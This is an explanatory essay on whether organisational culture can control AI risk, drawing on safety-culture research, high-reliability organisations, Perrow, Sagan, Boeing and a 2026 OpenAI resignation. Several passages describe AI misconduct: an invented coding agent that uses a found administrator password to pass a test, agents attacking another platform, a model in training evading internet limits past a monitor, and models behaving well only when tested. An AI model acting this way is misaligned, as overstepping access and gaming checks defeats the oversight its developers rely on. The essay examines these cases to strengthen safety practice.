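# Organisational culture as a control on AI risk

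## What organisational culture is and how it could control AI risk

Organisational culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that members of an organisation use to judge what is normal and right. Management scholars and sociologists have studied it for several decades, and investigators have named it among the causes of disasters at nuclear plants, on oil platforms and in spaceflight. It now also matters for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and for the firms, hospitals and public agencies that use them. Many AI developers publish principles, charters and safety policies, but how closely their staff follow them under deadline, with no outsider present, depends at least partly on culture.

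Risk managers call anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe a control. A relief valve on a boiler is a control, and so is a rule that two people must sign before a dangerous drug leaves the pharmacy. To treat culture as a control on AI risk is to claim that shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on hazards can do similar work, including in cases that no rule or device covers. (AI researchers also use "control" for techniques that restrain a model itself, which is a separate subject.)

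The claim is hard to assess because people mean such different things by "culture". In *Organisational culture*, Edgar Schein (1990) complained that popular writers used the word for everything from common patterns of behaviour to the new values that senior managers wanted to instil.

### Three levels of culture

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein himself defines culture more narrowly, as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has learned while solving the problems of surviving in its environment and holding together as a group. These assumptions have worked well enough for members to consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. A group therefore needs some shared history before it has a culture. A company that doubles its staff every year may have hardly any culture in Schein's sense, even if it has a list of values.

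Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided organisational culture into three levels. The first is artefacts, which are whatever a visitor can see or hear, including office layout, dress, rituals, organisation charts, charters and even the published list of values. The second is the values that members profess, including their ideals and rationalisations. The third and deepest is assumptions, which members treat as plain fact and do not debate; someone who questions one seems foreign or crazy. In an AI company, the safety policy on the website would be an artefact, and "safety comes first" would be a professed value. An assumption might be that a model which passes its tests is fit for release.

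Artefacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret, and Schein warned that outsiders who infer assumptions from them mostly project their own. Meta's former chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from older disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take the name as a sign that the company ranked product problems below growth. By Schein's standard, the name alone would not establish this, since it could have been a joke. The paper also cites much better evidence, a former employee's testimony that the company ignored its own research on harm to teenage girls.

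An assumption begins when a founder or manager suggests a way of doing things, the group tries it, and it works. Schein wrote in *Organizational Culture* (1983) that after enough repetitions, the value behind the suggestion becomes a belief about how things are, and people stop being aware of it. He distinguished this from a more stubborn kind of learning, in which a group adopts a habit because it relieves anxiety. People tend to keep such a habit indefinitely, since they will not willingly test whether the danger is still there. A pre-launch checklist could survive in this way because it reassures people, long after it has stopped catching problems.

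One of Schein's consulting cases illustrates how slowly this level changes. Alpha Power, an electricity and gas utility, faced criminal charges for allegedly failing to report asbestos after an accident. Its electrical workers saw themselves as heroes who kept the power on no matter what, and had a strong norm against reporting spills or safety problems that would embarrass the group. Over several years, the company tried to get workers to see reporting as heroic. Reporting environmental events became routine, but some safety problems continued wherever a report would have involved a workmate, because union members assumed that one never informs on another. The case is Schein's recollection and includes no figures, but it has the merit of recording a partial failure of his own project.

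Schein deliberately left behaviour out of his definition of culture because what people do depends on their situation as well as their assumptions. An engineer who keeps quiet about a fault may share an assumption that engineers do not make trouble, or she may have a bonus that depends on the launch date. Her silence would look the same either way, so anyone who credits culture with a good safety record, or blames it for a bad one, has to separate these two explanations, which is hard to do in most studies.

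### What people profess and what they do

Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, and his co-author Donald Schön approached the same gap by looking at how people act. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) held that people design their behaviour using theories of action that they carry in their heads. They report their espoused theory when someone asks, but their theory-in-use governs what they do. Schein regarded his basic assumptions as closely related to theories-in-use. He gave the example of Hewlett-Packard, which professed teamwork and consensus, while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. People are often unaware of their theory-in-use, so such a gap need not involve lying.

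For Argyris, an organisation learns to the extent that it detects and corrects error, which it can do in two ways. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit illustrates single-loop learning, because it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but leaves the setting alone. Double-loop learning would include checking whether 68 degrees was the right setting. In an organisation, single-loop learning means fixing the error within present policy, and double-loop learning means questioning the policy or the assumption behind it. Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning*, a guide to the 1978 book of that name by Argyris and Schön, traces the idea of double-loop learning to their 1974 book *Theory in Practice*.

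Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning without realising it. Most of the people he had studied acted on a theory-in-use of controlling others and winning, which works well enough until the theory itself is in dispute. He described a large newspaper whose top managers competed fiercely with one another and were sure that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. A year after both were in place, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system, where they were more difficult to raise. This is a single case, told by the adviser who had predicted the outcome, but it shows that any new safety procedure carries the danger that a company will correct what the procedure measures and lose sight of the rest.

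### Safety culture, drift and unlearning

Safety culture is the part of organisational culture that governs how people notice, report, weigh and act on hazards. The term dates from the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The safety test that preceded the explosion began many hours late because the reactor had to keep supplying factories working towards their end-of-quarter quotas, and the night shift did not recognise the dangerous state that resulted. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term in its summary report on the accident that year. It later defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. A British inquiry into the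 Ladbroke Grove rail crash defined it as the way people typically do things. Under the British definition every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, but under the nuclear definition an organisation can lack one.

A safety culture can decay without anyone deciding to weaken it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a departure from safe practice because no disaster has followed yet. Schein's account of learning helps explain why this happens to competent people. When a launch with a known fault ends well, the group treats it as a solution that worked. After several such launches, the group comes to assume that launching with the fault is safe. Where accidents are rare, the group may go years without any experience that corrects this assumption, and that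 experience may be the accident itself.

To reverse such a drift, an organisation has to unlearn, which means deliberately abandoning a belief or routine that once served it. This is unrelated to unlearning in computer science, which means removing data from a trained model. The idea goes back to a 1981 chapter by the Swedish management scholar Bo Hedberg. In its central sentence, reproduced by the medical education site LITFL, Hedberg wrote that knowledge grows and also becomes obsolete as reality changes, so understanding includes "discarding obsolete and misleading knowledge". The *Guest editorial* of a later journal issue on the subject notes that unlearning takes up only a small part of the chapter. Critics have objected that nobody can delete knowledge from an organisation when so much of it sits in habits and mental models. Many scholars therefore now describe unlearning as a process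 in which people act on the old belief less and less until it loses its influence.

Unlearning requires some willingness to be wrong. Management writers have extended the idea of humility from people to firms. Organisational humility is an organisation's readiness to treat its own safety judgements as possibly mistaken, seek outside expertise and act on unwelcome evidence. Argyris called for something similar when he wrote that learning requires an organisation to know when it cannot detect and correct its errors. Acting on the evidence is the hard part, since a company can invite critics in and still change nothing.

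### From a hazard to a changed routine

Culture can prevent an accident only indirectly. Kroll and colleagues write that it affects which safety actions are available, intelligible and legitimate, but people still have to perform them. Preventing a hazard takes five steps: someone notices the hazard, says so, and is heard by a person with authority; that person acts; and the organisation changes its routine so that the hazard does not return.

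In an invented example, a company plans to release a coding agent at nine on a Thursday morning. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by running software on its own. This one has passed its safety tests. At seven on Wednesday evening, an engineer reads the log of one test and sees that the agent lacked permission to open a folder, so it searched the machine, found an administrator's password in an old settings file and used it. The agent then finished the task, and the testing software recorded a pass.

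Where the culture is good, she calls the launch lead, who opens the log himself and postpones the release. Within a month, the company starts requiring someone to read how the agent obtained a pass before accepting it. But any of the five steps could go wrong without anyone breaking the company's rules.

People can fail to notice a problem because the rules require only a score above the pass mark. If team members assume that a pass means the agent is safe, nobody opens the log, or somebody reads it and admires the agent's resourcefulness. Kroll and colleagues list treating benchmark results as proof of safety among the typical forms of poor risk perception in AI. It may also matter that two earlier versions borrowed passwords in testing without consequence.

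Suppose that she does see the problem. Company policy obliges staff to report incidents and defines an incident as harm to a user or an outside system. No such harm has occurred, so she can comply with the policy without reporting anything. Her team may also lack psychological safety, the shared belief that members can raise concerns without punishment. Or she may report the problem but understate it. Argyris observed that people low in a hierarchy protect themselves by withholding information or doctoring it before they pass it up. She could write "unexpected file access in test environment, low severity", which would be accurate enough to pass.

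Her report then has to reach someone who can stop the launch. A reviewer must read each report within one working day, and reads hers on Thursday afternoon. Even that might not help. Argyris argued that senior managers need abstract figures that show results and leave out the processes behind them, because no one could run a large organisation on local detail. The hazard in her report consists entirely of local detail, and the launch lead sees a table with one open item of low severity. Warnings can also change on the way up. Kroll and colleagues recount that an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank exposed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates, and the risk department responded by altering core assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

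If the launch lead does read the log, he must weigh the risk and record his reasons. He records that the behaviour occurred only in testing, that the company will monitor the agent after release, and that a competitor launches next week. Kroll and colleagues write that permission to raise a concern does not by itself prevent the outcome. They argue that the organisation must also agree beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue it from scratch at eight in the evening.

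He may postpone after all. Engineers delete the settings file, the agent passes again without borrowing a password, and the release goes out on Friday. The team holds its review within the thirty days the rules allow and closes the matter. This is single-loop learning, because the team has removed the password without changing its assumption about passing scores, and the next agent will find another way round an obstacle.

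Even if each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 59 per cent of hazards would lead to a changed routine. In practice the steps are unlikely to be independent, since one assumption, such as faith in test scores, can weaken all five. Failures would then cluster, with some organisations acting on most warnings and others on almost none. Each failure in the invented company also involved something the rules left people to decide, such as what to look at, what to call an incident, how to word a report or how much weight to give it. Better rules would reduce that discretion but hardly eliminate it.

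People disagree about how much to expect of culture in that remaining space. Some regard it as the main safeguard, because no rulebook anticipates every hazard. Others think that incentives and outside checks decide what organisations do, and that culture mostly follows from these. Sceptics doubt that anyone can create a culture deliberately, and suspect that talk of culture often replaces action. They disagree on five questions: whether written values change what people do, whether AI companies keep commitments that come to conflict with their interests, whether organisations can admit mistakes and unlearn old practices, whether a better culture means fewer accidents, and what makes people follow safety norms when nobody observes their work.

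## The case for culture as the main safeguard

The case for culture starts from the decisions that rules leave to people. In AI there may be more and more of these decisions, because each more capable model can bring hazards that nobody anticipated. Even where rules exist, a manager who wants to launch can often find a reading of them that allows it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, believes that determined people can game any set of rules. As he thought about possible laws and company safety plans, he increasingly concluded that none would work without a strong safety culture.

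Outside inspectors do not remove the difficulty, because they depend heavily on what staff have noticed and recorded. If an engineer records the use of a borrowed password as "unexpected file access, low severity", an inspector who reads the file a month later may learn nothing more. People who regard culture as the main safeguard therefore think it does more than fill the gaps between rules, because rules, tests and audits work only as well as the staff who carry them out want them to.

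In 1968, for example, American air traffic controllers protesting about their working conditions caused severe delays by keeping aircraft as far apart as the regulations required. Normal service had relied on controllers judging when a smaller gap was enough. That judgement may have been skill or a drift towards an accident, and nobody could have told which from the rulebook.

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, the psychologist Karl Weick (1987) argued that an organisation facing surprises needs people on the spot to act without waiting for orders, but also needs their actions to fit together. He argued that a culture of shared assumptions makes both possible, because managers can safely leave decisions to people who have learned to judge situations in the same way. He also observed that some organisations cannot learn by trial and error, because a single error may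 do more harm than they can contain. They have to learn instead from simulations, imagination and the stories that experienced staff tell newcomers.

### Organisations that rarely fail

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how such organisations avoid accidents. They were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist turned policy scholar Gene Rochlin, and the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts. The team studied the federal air traffic control system, the electricity company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and two of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They relied mainly on fieldwork, in which they watched people work, interviewed them and went to sea with the carriers.

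*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier flight deck where a very young crew, with many newcomers each year, lands aircraft about a minute apart. The ship is formally a strict hierarchy, and the researchers found that rank governed routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) reports a similar shift among air traffic controllers.

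Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five habits, which they popularised in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). One habit is preoccupation with failure, which means treating a small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. In their best-known example, a seaman on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported the loss, the crew sent airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and his superiors commended him at a ceremony the next day. An AI company with this habit would hold up a release because an agent used someone else's password during a test, even if the agent passed, and would thank the engineer who noticed.

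Reluctance to simplify means considering several explanations at once. The political scientist Paul Schulman, who studied Diablo Canyon, found that departments there held different views of how the plant worked and might fail, and that managers valued the disagreement. He called this conceptual slack. When an AI model does something odd in testing, the equivalent would be to ask security staff, the model's trainers and people who know its intended users for their explanations before anyone dismisses the result as a bug.

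Sensitivity to operations is close attention to what is happening now. Navy crews say an officer "has the bubble" when he can hold the whole state of operations in his head, and an officer who feels he is losing the bubble should tell the others. Few AI companies could easily copy this, because someone on each shift would have to know what every agent inside the company was doing and which systems it could reach, and a single experiment may involve hundreds of agents.

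Commitment to resilience means preparing to contain errors that nobody managed to prevent. When the wind shifts and an airport has to reverse the direction of its landings, controllers gather around the radar screens, work out new routes together, and then return to their own posts. Staff from several teams at an AI company could similarly practise stopping a running agent and cancelling its passwords within minutes.

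The fifth habit, deference to expertise, means that the people with the most relevant knowledge make decisions, whatever their rank. On the carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger, without asking a superior first, and he would not be punished for being wrong. In an AI company with this habit, a junior tester could stop a launch herself. The engineer in the earlier example would not have had to persuade the launch lead at eight in the evening.

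The obvious weakness of these findings is that the researchers picked organisations that had already succeeded. A study of survivors cannot show that the failures lacked the same habits. Perhaps some airline or chemical plant also rewarded staff for reporting bad news, deferred to its experts and had a disaster anyway. A before-and-after comparison, such as the one the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines allows, is better evidence of cause. Charles Perrow, whose theory that some systems are bound to fail was a contrast to the Berkeley work, did not accept its optimism.

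The habits may also depend on conditions that AI companies lack. A carrier on exercises can send its planes elsewhere when a tool goes missing without losing customers to a competitor. If freedom from commercial pressure explains both the habits and the safety record, copying the habits alone would achieve less than their advocates hope. Schein thought that a group needs shared history before it has a culture, which raises a doubt about fast-growing companies. The research does answer that doubt, because the carriers kept their culture while replacing much of the crew each year. They did so by continually training newcomers and keeping a core of experienced sailors to teach them.

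### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to launch. He is not a programmer or data scientist, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as closer to Washington and its think tanks than to Silicon Valley. Few people are likely to have known OpenAI's written rules better, which lends some weight to his view that the industry must look deeper than rules and laws, to culture.

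He mainly criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing AI systems in steps and improving safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". The reasoning is that if a company adds a safeguard only after it has seen a problem, each new kind of problem has to happen at least once.

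How much this matters depends on how bad the first occurrence is. In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the method had worked well for chatbots. But agents act in the world, so the first occurrence may now be a break-in at another company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Robinson expects such failures to grow as systems become more capable.

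Robinson cited a second incident. According to a summary of his essay in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, OpenAI improved its security after July but later reported that a model in training had got round the limits on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff but failed to switch the model off automatically. Robinson also pointed to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had admitted that faulty settings disabled some of its safeguards. He blamed these failures more on a hasty, careless way of working than on chance mistakes.

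The incidents fit Robinson's diagnosis, though they do not prove it. A switch can also fail at a careful company, and nobody has published how often such failures happen at AI companies with different cultures. One of the two OpenAI incidents occurred during testing and the other during training, and neither involved a product that customers were using. They therefore count against a general habit of trial and error more than against releasing products in steps, which is what "iterative deployment" ordinarily means. If anything, this makes his worry broader, since a company could give up early releases and still have accidents of this kind.

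Trial and error also assumes that companies will get another chance after a failure. Robinson cited a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If this is possible, Robinson argued, companies cannot count on correcting their mistakes afterwards. Weick had made the same point about organisations whose errors spread too far to contain. The argument has force even for someone who thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, provided they accept that it would be permanent.

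Robinson traced the problem to temperament as well as method. He called for a humility "that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence", and said that OpenAI's approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they came up. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes both passages. Something similar would follow from Schein's account of how assumptions form. A company that grew large by releasing early and repairing later has had years of evidence that this approach works, so its staff may no longer see it as a choice.

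### Two proposed changes

Robinson's first proposal is that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague in his years at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or preventing financial collapses. Mowshowitz says that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google don't hire such people either. A list of hires could prove them wrong, but the fact that Robinson never met such a colleague is evidence that any who worked at OpenAI had little influence on launches.

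These experts would mainly bring redundancy, which means arranging safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster. In the WBOI interview, Robinson gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight remains safe because other checks protect the passengers from that mistake. By this standard, a monitor that warns staff about a runaway model should be backed by a separate cut-off that works even if the monitor's own switch fails. Robinson wrote that AI companies operate with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear plants, although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes this comparison at length.

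His second proposal is that companies should not build models significantly more capable than today's until new science can ensure that those models will make safe choices when nobody is looking. Current tests may not establish this. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* explains his concern that a model may recognise a safety test, behave well to earn a good score, and act quite differently in use. This proposal is by far the more demanding, because a company could hire aviation engineers without delaying a launch, but would have to delay it to wait for a scientific discovery.

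OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said it was also tightening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Voice of Sikkim had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception.

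That cancellation is better evidence than the statement, because the company gave up a product. It shows that a bad test result could stop a launch at OpenAI, at least in the autumn of 2026, when the public was watching. But Robinson complained about how problems come to light, and most of the measures Pusateri listed would strengthen particular safeguards without addressing the optimism Robinson described, so both accounts could be true.

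Robinson is also a single witness, and he had already decided to leave. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak out was his own. His employers and colleagues have so far disputed his conclusions more than his facts.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, publicly agreed with Robinson and went further. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it had perhaps made sense briefly in the era of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, but made no sense now that people had linked many deaths to AI.

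An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon told him that he should not regret it. Roon called iterative deployment "a massive success" and argued that if developers had now learned that it was too dangerous to scale AI much further, they had learned this through iterative deployment. This is partly right, because staff could not have discovered everything about how the public would use a chatbot just by thinking about it. But roon's defence would fit almost any outcome, since even a release that causes trouble counts as a useful lesson. It also works only while the harm from such releases remains tolerable.

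Brundage answered that people meant very different things by the phrase. He had no regrets if it meant that a company should not sit on a system forever and should get some real-world experience. He objected that it had become an excuse for sloppiness, with companies shipping products whose flaws they already knew about. Such a release gets the product out sooner without helping the company learn any faster. This distinction is more useful than the argument over whether the doctrine succeeded, because someone could apply it to individual launches. They could ask what the company already knew on the day and what it expected to learn that testing could not have shown. In the invented case of the coding agent, a release with the borrowed password on record would plainly fail this test.

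Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, accepted part of the criticism. He called its central claim, that professional safety engineering from other fields is not well enough established in AI, "substantial and correct". He thought that organisational practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents a year later, and that every AI organisation had to improve. An employee has little to gain from conceding this about his own company, so his concession is stronger evidence than an outside critic's agreement. However, he did not say that the culture was broken, and his account treats OpenAI's earlier conduct as adequate for its time.

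Much of the dispute is about timing. Achiam thinks the change is happening now, and Robinson says today's systems are far more dangerous than those of even six months ago. Brundage thinks the justification may have run out soon after GPT-3. Mowshowitz denies that the need is new, because a company has to prepare for its future systems as well as its current ones. He seems right about this. Training engineers and building independent safeguards take time, so a company that starts only when its models become dangerous will operate dangerous models without protection while it catches up.

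### Machines that their makers do not understand

A harder objection to Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants and airports is that those industries understand their technology well. A reactor designer can calculate how quickly the core will heat up if a pump stops, and so how many spare pumps the plant needs, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation for how a new model will behave when it detects no monitoring.

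Redundancy in particular depends on knowing how things fail. If two mechanics each miss one fault in a hundred, and they make their mistakes independently, only one fault in ten thousand gets past both. But two automated monitors built in similar ways may overlook the same behaviour, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Unlike a mechanical fault, an AI agent may also look for a way past the checks, and some agents have already found ways out of the environments meant to contain them.

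Robinson accepts much of this. In the WBOI interview, he asked what would happen if an AI system became better at escaping its container than people were at keeping it in. From then on, he said, people would have to rely on the system wanting to do the right thing. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend, is a science problem, not an engineering one. More money or effort would not be enough, because "we don't know how". His second proposal answers the objection, and in making it he concedes that the culture of a well-run airport would not be enough.

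Mowshowitz thinks Robinson still underestimates the problem. He agrees that OpenAI's safety culture is badly broken and that the one Robinson wants would be a great improvement. But he regards Robinson's version as ordinary industrial safety, suited to what companies needed six months ago, and believes it would fail against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He describes Robinson's worries as mundane, which is not quite fair, because Robinson said on the radio that loss of control worried him most, although he thought it was probably still a little way off.

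Mowshowitz's remarks about Anthropic are more troubling for the case for culture. He says that the company puts considerable effort into maintaining a safety culture, and that this shows in conversations with its technical staff. But he has also met people there who think that every problem is an ordinary one and that they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals. These are one commentator's impressions, and he gives no numbers. If they are accurate, a company can become proud of its good habits and mistake them for a solution to a problem they do not address. Weick and Sutcliffe would reply that such a company has not kept up the habits, since people preoccupied with failure should distrust their own record. But they could say the same after almost any accident, so it is hard to imagine one that would count against their theory.

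Although culture cannot supply missing science, it can affect whether people at a company admit that the science is missing and whether they then wait for it while competitors go ahead. Robinson doubts that the companies will do this without outside help. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight for a change in its thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. He also wrote that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside, and suggested on the radio that government could expect redundancy from every AI developer.

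## The case that incentives and outside checks decide

A rival view holds that culture follows pressure. Robinson conceded much of this when he concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. Staff learn what is normal largely from what their company funds, promotes and ships. If a company's survival depends on launching before its competitors, its staff will tend to develop assumptions that suit launching early, whatever the founders wrote in the charter. People who hold this view would rather work on laws, liability, ownership and inspection, and expect habits to change in response. Some also doubt that any culture could make certain technologies safe.

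### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known version of that doubt in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew from his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He classified systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little room to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a badly run course rarely disrupts another department. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple, familiar ways.

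Where a system has both properties, small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it rarely happens. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies the theory to AI and stresses that operators cannot make sense of such an accident while it is happening. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, so the second gauge added to the confusion.

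Perrow also thought that no way of organising people could solve the problem, because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs two incompatible kinds of control. It needs decentralised control because the people on the spot have to work out what is going on, and central control because the response has to be immediate and rehearsed. The main reply from those who emphasise culture is Weick's claim that shared assumptions allow local freedom and common purpose together.

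AI agents could plausibly have both of Perrow's properties. Suppose a hundred agents share a store of files. One leaves itself a note about a task, a second reads the note as an instruction, and a third, which has the necessary password, carries it out. Each agent has done roughly what its developers intended, and the sequence takes seconds. A careful team might have prevented this accident, but Perrow would expect another combination that the team had not imagined.

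### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory, the Berkeley researchers' more hopeful account, against the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard case for Perrow. The weapons had political leaders' attention, ample money, many redundant safeguards and disciplined crews who trained constantly, and none had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. If high-reliability theory held anywhere, the records should have shown few close calls.

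Sagan found many close calls with nuclear weapons. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm ring the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors into the air. The pilots knew there would be no drills at that level of alert, so they believed war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

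In some cases the safeguards created the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or the equipment had failed. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs. In January 1968 it caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in the bombs went off. Sagan argued that a crash on the base itself could have looked to commanders in the United States like the start of an attack.

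Sagan also doubted that the armed forces had learned much from such episodes. Commanders had reasons to blame individual operators, report selectively to their superiors and describe an incident as proof that the safeguards worked. Safety competed with readiness for war and with the interests of rival commands, even though nobody wanted an accident. This part of his argument connects Perrow's theory about the structure of systems to the claim that incentives decide.

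Near-accidents are ambiguous evidence, however. Sagan saw the officer's dash to the runway as luck, but the Berkeley researchers could call it the sort of improvisation they had praised. Perrow's prediction is also hard to test, because the system may be retired before an inevitable accident happens. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories by considering how organisations change over time. On this account, good habits keep an organisation reliable for a while, but local practice slowly departs from written procedure as people find more efficient ways to work. They can then no longer coordinate closely when an emergency suddenly requires it.

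### Production pressure and the 737 MAX

A safety margin takes up time or money every day but is rarely needed. A manager who cuts two days from a test schedule can show the saving at once, while the added risk stays invisible. If nothing goes wrong, people come to see the shorter schedule as normal, a process called normalisation of deviance, and it becomes the starting point for the next cut.

Perrow thought the strength of this pressure depended on who would suffer from an accident and who could complain. In shipping, owners pressed captains to keep to schedule in bad weather, insurers covered the losses, and the dead were mostly sailors with little influence. Airlines had better incentives, since passengers could avoid a carrier after a crash, politicians and executives flew too, and pilots had strong unions.

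Even aviation's incentives can fail, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and it chose to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

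Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning this software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful use on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence, although the version on the MAX differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots. Boeing also had a financial reason not to draw attention to unfamiliar software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the new model. The outside check was also weak because the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

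People who stress culture also cite Boeing. They often date its decline to the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, financial managers displaced an engineering culture. If so, the culture changed because different people were in charge and rewarded different things, which fits the incentive view fairly well. However, Boeing had competed with Airbus for decades before the MAX, so competition alone cannot explain why safety margins eroded when they did.

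The crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than a second sensor and some training would have cost. The company therefore had a strong financial reason to be careful, but a penalty influences a decision only if the decision-makers expect it.

### A game between two companies

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how competition can push companies to rush when they would all prefer to be careful. Companies A and B each choose whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

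| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 from being careful and 2 from rushing. Rushing therefore gains A 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

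If rushing carries an expected loss of *c*, A gets either 4 − *c* or 2 − *c* by rushing, and care becomes the better choice once *c* is greater than 1. The law could create such a loss. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 15 gives a *c* of 1.5. Engineers could also create it if they would refuse to skip tests and the company would lose 1.5 as a result. When both companies face this expected loss, both are careful, so each gets 3 and neither incurs the loss.

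The result is much worse when only one company has such staff. If A's engineers refuse to rush and B's do not, A gets 1 and B gets 4. If both companies were reckless, each would get 2, so A's good culture leaves it 1 worse off and B 2 better off. A careful company could lose money, and eventually customers and investors, to a careless rival unless something outside the companies also restrains that rival.

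A culture that is strong enough at one level of stakes can also fail when the stakes rise. If the market doubles and all payoffs double with it, the company's gain from rushing rises from 1 to 2, whatever its rival does. Engineers whose refusal costs the company 1.5 could prevent a rushed launch before, but now the company does better by launching despite their refusal. Unlike a fixed fine, a fine set as a share of revenue would grow with the market. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate may be an example of a commitment failing as the stakes rose.

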